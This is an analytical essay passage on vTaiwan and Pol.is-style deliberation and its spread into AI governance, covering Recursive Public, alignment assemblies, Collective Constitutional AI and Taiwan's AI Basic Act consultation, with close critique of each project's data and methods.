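Tang described Join as basically the same process as vTaiwan, with senior civil servants in place of the g0v volunteers. The government has used Pol.is on it too. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane people convicted of drunk driving, sexual assault or child abuse. They split into three groups, which supported caning, opposed it, or wanted something harsher. The statements that won broad agreement were about preventing the crimes, and by August 2018 officials were considering alcohol locks and the confiscation of drunk drivers' cars. A yes-or-no petition would not have produced these ideas. Join also reached an older and less technical public than vTaiwan, and had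 nearly five million users by 2018.

There is a good case that vTaiwan's method survived inside the government. Join improved on it in one respect, because replying became a routine duty for civil servants and no longer depended on a sympathetic minister. But much of the discussion was lost. Bertelsmann Stiftung found little in-depth interaction in the petition process. Chen concluded that Join was better established in the ministries than vTaiwan but had less influence on policy, because officials did not discuss how to bring participants' opinions into their decisions.

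Noveck defends vTaiwan more modestly than her title suggests. She concedes that its early success did not lead to lasting impact, as she had long feared, but argues that this is not unusual. Madrid's platform, Decide Madrid, attracted almost half a million sign-ups and 28,000 proposals, one of which became policy. vTaiwan did well by comparison, since it contributed to at least two acts of parliament, though Barcelona's record suggests that Madrid is a rather low standard.

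### vTaiwan since the relaunch

vTaiwan is now a small volunteer group with no direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*, a profile by an organisation that promotes public participation, counts five to seven active contributors and about 50 participants per event. Li Vigni reports that the volunteers still meet every week, but sometimes struggle to get data from government staff when a consultation has run on a government server.

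In July 2024 Taiwan passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which strengthened the government's powers against online fraud. vTaiwan's volunteers thought the debate had neglected the risk to human rights, because the public was angry about losing money to fraud, and in December they held an event on the law. They first collected votes on Pol.is, then used large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise what each opinion group believed. People then discussed the most divisive points at a meeting held in person and online. Most participants were well educated and aged between 20 and 40.

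The volunteers also had a model rewrite participants' statements to remove offensive or emotional language. One statement contained the word 車手, which can mean an ordinary driver but also someone who withdraws cash for a fraud gang and may be its victim. The model replaced it with a phrase that Cui translates as "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters", which confused the other participants. Such an error is serious in a method based on voting, because the votes no longer measure support for what the author meant. vTaiwan says that a person always reviews the output, but the review evidently did not catch this mistake in time.

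To get the government's attention, vTaiwan submitted a proposal on the fraud law through Join, like any other petitioner. The proposal passed the threshold, and a follow-up meeting was due in October 2025. It is unclear whether the meeting led to any change in the law. Cui says some members of the ruling party took an interest in the results, but that the group has no figures on how many policies it has influenced.

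Official interest in new forms of deliberation has continued without vTaiwan. On 10 November 2026 the Taiwan Foundation for Democracy, which the speaker of parliament chairs, had an AI agent lead a group of citizens in a discussion of mobile phones in schools. Tang joined online. The agent had to give everyone a fair hearing and keep a running summary of where they agreed and disagreed (王, 2026, *台灣民主基金會舉辦「AI審議」論壇 嘗試以人工智慧代理人擔任桌長*).

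## How did the method reach AI governance, and what has it achieved there?

Companies that train chatbots have to decide how the chatbots should answer questions on which users disagree. A few employees make these choices for people in many countries. In 2023 several researchers, some of them connected with vTaiwan, thought Pol.is could give the public a say in these decisions. It costs little to run with a thousand people, and it identifies statements that opposed groups accept.

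### From Taiwanese law to AI

In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) start from the premise that humanity should be able to choose its own future. Any powerful system, whether a government, a company or an advanced AI, pushes the world towards some futures and away from others. If one system became powerful enough, whoever chose its aims would in effect choose everybody's future, so they conclude that humanity as a whole should choose those aims. They define the "will of humanity" as every person's considered preferences among all possible futures, represented as a table with one row per person. An "alignment system" would use this table to decide what to do.

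The table resembles the one Pol.is builds from votes, but it is too large to build in practice. Konya and colleagues call an alignment system "global" if it is meant to follow everyone's will and "local" if it follows only some people's, such as the residents a local government affects. By this definition, vTaiwan is a local alignment system for Taiwan's digital laws.

The argument is weakest where it moves from local systems to global ones. Turning the table into a decision requires a rule, and Konya and colleagues take no position on which rule is right. Group-informed consensus is one option, but its results depend on how the software divides people into groups. vTaiwan's organisers could list and invite most of the parties with a stake in Uber, but nobody can do that for a chatbot with users all over the world.

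The method spread partly because the people involved knew one another. Konya and colleagues developed their paper in a discussion forum that ran for seven months from March 2023. Its members included Colin Megill of Pol.is and Saffron Huang of the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation that later worked with the AI company Anthropic. Tang also promoted the method directly. In a transcript from moda, Taiwan's digital ministry, Tang described Pol.is to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and said that vTaiwan had passed "half a dozen laws" as well as regulations. That is far fewer than the 26 laws in other accounts. In another conversation on the moda site, with OpenAI's James Hairston, Tang argued for "open red teaming", or letting outsiders look for faults in the most advanced models.

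### Recursive Public

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to try out ways of collecting "democratic inputs to AI". One team consisted of vTaiwan, the British think tank Chatham House and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes what the team did. The name refers to the team's plan to feed the results of each consultation into the next, because they thought AI would change too quickly for a single vote to settle much.

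The team recruited 528 people internationally, 327 young people through a Chatham House network, and 212 people in Taiwan. On Pol.is, the international participants discussed priorities for governing AI. The young people and the Taiwanese participants discussed the narrower question of which principles should guide AI on subjects where human rights may conflict with local culture or law, and whether its answers should depend on where people use it. Agreement varied widely.

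| Participants and subject | Statements | At least 70% agreement | At least 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| International: priorities for AI governance | 389 | 307 (79%) | 171 (44%) |
| Young people: human rights and local culture | 51 | 2 (4%) | 0 |
| Taiwan: human rights and local culture | 75 | 43 (57%) | 2 (3%) |

Devine and colleagues conclude that the public agrees about AI in general but may disagree over specific decisions. This supports a common objection to such exercises, that people agree only because the principles are vague. For example, 75 people agreed that transparency about AI needs legislation and 6 disagreed, but a company or parliament would still have to decide who must disclose what.

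However, the figures don't isolate the effect of a narrower question. The Taiwanese participants agreed far more often than the young people, although both groups discussed the same question, so who took part and which statements they wrote must have mattered too.

Some of the "division" among the young people also looks like agreement. Devine and colleagues illustrate the division with the statement that ChatGPT should give different answers on women's rights depending on the country, but 79% of those who took a side rejected it (207 to 55). Opinion was more evenly split on whether AI tools in very religious countries should reflect those countries' religious traditions, with 144 in favour and 106 against. A developer trying to follow both majorities would have to decide what to do when a religious tradition concerns women's rights.

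The team tested language models for summarising the results. Talk to the City, a tool from the AI Objectives Institute, groups statements by their meaning, whereas Pol.is groups people by their votes. The tool helped analysts find that participants mostly agreed about digital rights and the environmental costs of AI, and disagreed more about geopolitics. The team also had Anthropic's Claude summarise the young people's discussion, and found that its summary matched the human ones well. But the vote totals in Claude's summary can't be right if they are meant to add up the votes on each theme. Its highest "disagree" total for any theme is 104, about half the number of votes cast against the single statement on women's rights.

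About 40 people in Taiwan also met face to face. Most agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased or discriminatory, but they disagreed about who should. They also wanted users to be able to switch between different kinds of output, but did not agree on whether models should adapt to local norms.

The participants were far from representative of the world's population. In the international group, 52% lived in the UK, about 65% were men, and about half worked in or around AI. Devine and colleagues reply that vTaiwan never relied on representative samples but tried to get the important "voices in the room", and that a consultation can deliberately include experts or an affected minority. This defence is reasonable when the organisers know whose voices they need, but less convincing for a general question about AI, where newsletters and professional contacts largely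 determined who took part.

The bigger difference from vTaiwan was that no public body was prepared to act on the results. The team sent them to OpenAI, which had not committed to following them. Devine and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested that the next trial address one specific company decision and give participants limited power over it.

### Alignment assemblies

Tang and the Collective Intelligence Project introduced "alignment assemblies" in 2023 for ordinary people to discuss how AI should develop. Taiwan's digital ministry planned an online stage on Pol.is in June and face-to-face meetings in July, and it held workshops in Taipei and Tainan. In a later ministry transcript, Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute said that people respond more strongly to someone's voice than to text. Later in the same conversation, Tang said there had been no way to import the workshop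 video into the analysis, and that it was on "a hard drive somewhere".

In the United States, the Collective Intelligence Project and OpenAI surveyed a thousand people and held a roundtable. According to moda, while they were still writing their report, Tang told an audience that nobody wanted OpenAI "randomly adjusting a monoculture for everyone". This was an early impression, and OpenAI could not learn from it which adjustments people would have preferred.

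The ministry recruited differently for a 2024 assembly on AI-generated scam advertisements. According to Tang, it texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 respondents who matched the population statistically. They deliberated in groups of ten, and a participant had to persuade the other nine before the group put an idea forward. AI only facilitated the discussion. This design removes much of the self-selection, although people still had to answer the message. The assembly also concerned a harm that the government could legislate against, and parliament passed its law on online fraud that July. The assembly may well have influenced the law, but public anger about fraud was pushing legislators in the same direction.

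Tang has since said that the ministry now holds assemblies for "every category of AI risk", where the people harmed decide the terms on which AI systems may enter Taiwan. This would be a remarkable change in how a country regulates AI, but it is Tang's own description, and the 2024 assembly alone does not establish it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic trained a model on the results. It already used Constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, the "constitution", and a model uses them to judge which of two possible responses is better. These judgements then serve as training data. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public supply the principles (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

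They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI after pilot runs without this filter produced poor data, so the sample represents, at best, Americans who had already heard of the technology. The invitation, reproduced in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

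Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant. (Huang and colleagues give the average as 34, but that is the number of votes per submitted statement.) The organisers contributed 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

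Turning the votes into a constitution took several steps:

1. Moderators removed duplicate, offensive, unclear and irrelevant statements, leaving 275.
2. Pol.is divided the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by group-informed consensus.
3. They took statements from the top until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest score they accepted was 0.723, which a statement would reach with about 85% support in both groups.
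4. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule. The objection has some merit, since a minority that Pol.is does not identify as a group can still lose every vote. But the threshold was much stricter than a majority and gave each of the two groups something close to a veto.

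The researchers' own choices seem to me a more serious issue than majority rule.

Moderators dropped the statement that AI should report illegal activity, for instance, because the model had no means of doing so. Matching the length of Anthropic's constitution made training easier, but participants had no say in that limit. They also could not say which principles mattered most, or what the model should do when two conflicted. Huang and colleagues acknowledge all of this but defend the process as fair because every participant had an equal chance to vote and contribute. They publish the data so that others can try different choices.

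About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
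| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a lead of 22 points means that people would prefer the standard model's response about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the two models equivalent on harmlessness, although they report that this difference was barely statistically significant. On a test of social bias, the public model had lower bias scores in all nine categories, including disability. It also answered some questions that the standard model refused. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained the evidence that the landing was real.

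These results show that a public constitution doesn't have to make a model noticeably less capable. It is unclear whether the model followed the public's principles, because the researchers had no direct test of that. According to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

The experiment's one effect on a product was a principle about respect for disability rights, which Anthropic added to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The company chose which of the public's ideas to adopt. Huang and colleagues note that their method did not address public input into a company's organisation or governance. For example, nobody asked participants whether Anthropic should build a more powerful chatbot.

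### vTaiwan's consultation on AI regulation

In December 2024 vTaiwan returned to its original subject, Taiwanese law. It worked with the Taiwan Network Information Center to ask what the country should consider when regulating AI, and to collect opinions for a proposed AI Basic Act. Yang and Bachmann helped design the process and analysed the results in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

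By 17 December, 104 people had voted on Pol.is, which divided them into five opinion groups. The organisers used ChatGPT to interpret the groups and drew a decision tree of the issues that separated them. Three days later, 44 people discussed the five most divisive statements at a workshop in Taipei. They rated each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), heard from people with different views, and then rated it again.

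This measured something that Pol.is alone had not shown in the Uber consultation, namely whether people changed their minds after hearing one another. Many did:

- On whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes, the average moved from −0.17 to 0.69.
- On whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, 53.1% of participants changed their answer. The average fell from −0.03 to −0.34, so discussion made the group slightly less favourable to disclosure.
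- On whether the market should deal with AI's impact on industry, only 30% changed their answer, and people remained divided.

Yang and Bachmann give two definitions of their polarisation measure. In the text, it is the spread of answers divided by the width of the scale, which cannot exceed 0.5. Their values of 0.75 for disclosure and 0.95 for the market must therefore follow the definition in their figure, the spread after discussion divided by the spread before. The spread fell by 25% on disclosure but only 5% on the market.

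The workshop had no comparison group, so some of the changes may reflect people answering inconsistently on a five-point scale. Participants could also see the group's votes in real time, and Yang and Bachmann accept that this may have drawn them towards the prevailing opinion. They suggest secret voting when the stakes are high. The attendees chose themselves, and the organisers collected no demographic data, so there is no way to tell whose opinions shifted. The workshop is better evidence that a structured discussion can change some people's views than of what people in Taiwan wanted from an AI law.

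Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2025. It sets out seven principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, and leaves much of the detailed regulation to government agencies. Two statements from the workshop, on stereotypes and on holding developers accountable for harm, overlap with these principles. But similar principles appear in AI guidelines around the world, and legislators could easily have included them without vTaiwan.

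### Public input in 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have bound itself to the result of a public consultation. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed about a thousand people from different countries on how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants, and made some changes to it. The sample was more international than Anthropic's, but OpenAI still decided which changes to accept.

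Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It lists Anthropic staff and several Claude models as authors and thanks external reviewers for their feedback. Reviewers can improve a text, but a company picks them and can ignore their advice, much as a ministry could ignore vTaiwan's recommendations.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Companies would no longer choose the question, so the assembly could discuss how fast AI should advance, which Anthropic's participants could not. Its independence would also make its decisions harder to enforce.

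Governments have continued to use consultations of this kind. In May 2026, Tang said in a conversation published on SayIt (2026) that California had just invited residents to describe how AI automation affects their work. Tang hoped the results would inform legal or economic responses to the AI companies. Introducing an October interview with Tang in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, Frazier (2026) argues that opinion polls give only a broad indication of which AI rules the public would accept. This is a good reason to let people discuss specific proposals, though the earlier projects suggest that they will then agree less.

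Tang's proposals have moved partly away from asking the public to write rules for one large model. In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green propose that communities have many small AI systems that they can own, inspect, correct and switch off. A care home or a school would decide how its system should behave and revise that decision as problems came up. This would avoid having to find principles that suit the whole world and would give the people consulted control over the system. Tang and Green say their approach complements work on the most advanced models but does not solve the problem of controlling them.

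Tang wants outsiders to be able to verify what those models are doing. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang does not think all AI development needs to slow down. Tang wants translation, for example, to keep accelerating, and wants computing power redirected from poorly understood systems to uses known to be safe. Someone would still have to decide which uses count as safe, and companies have so far kept that kind of decision for themselves.
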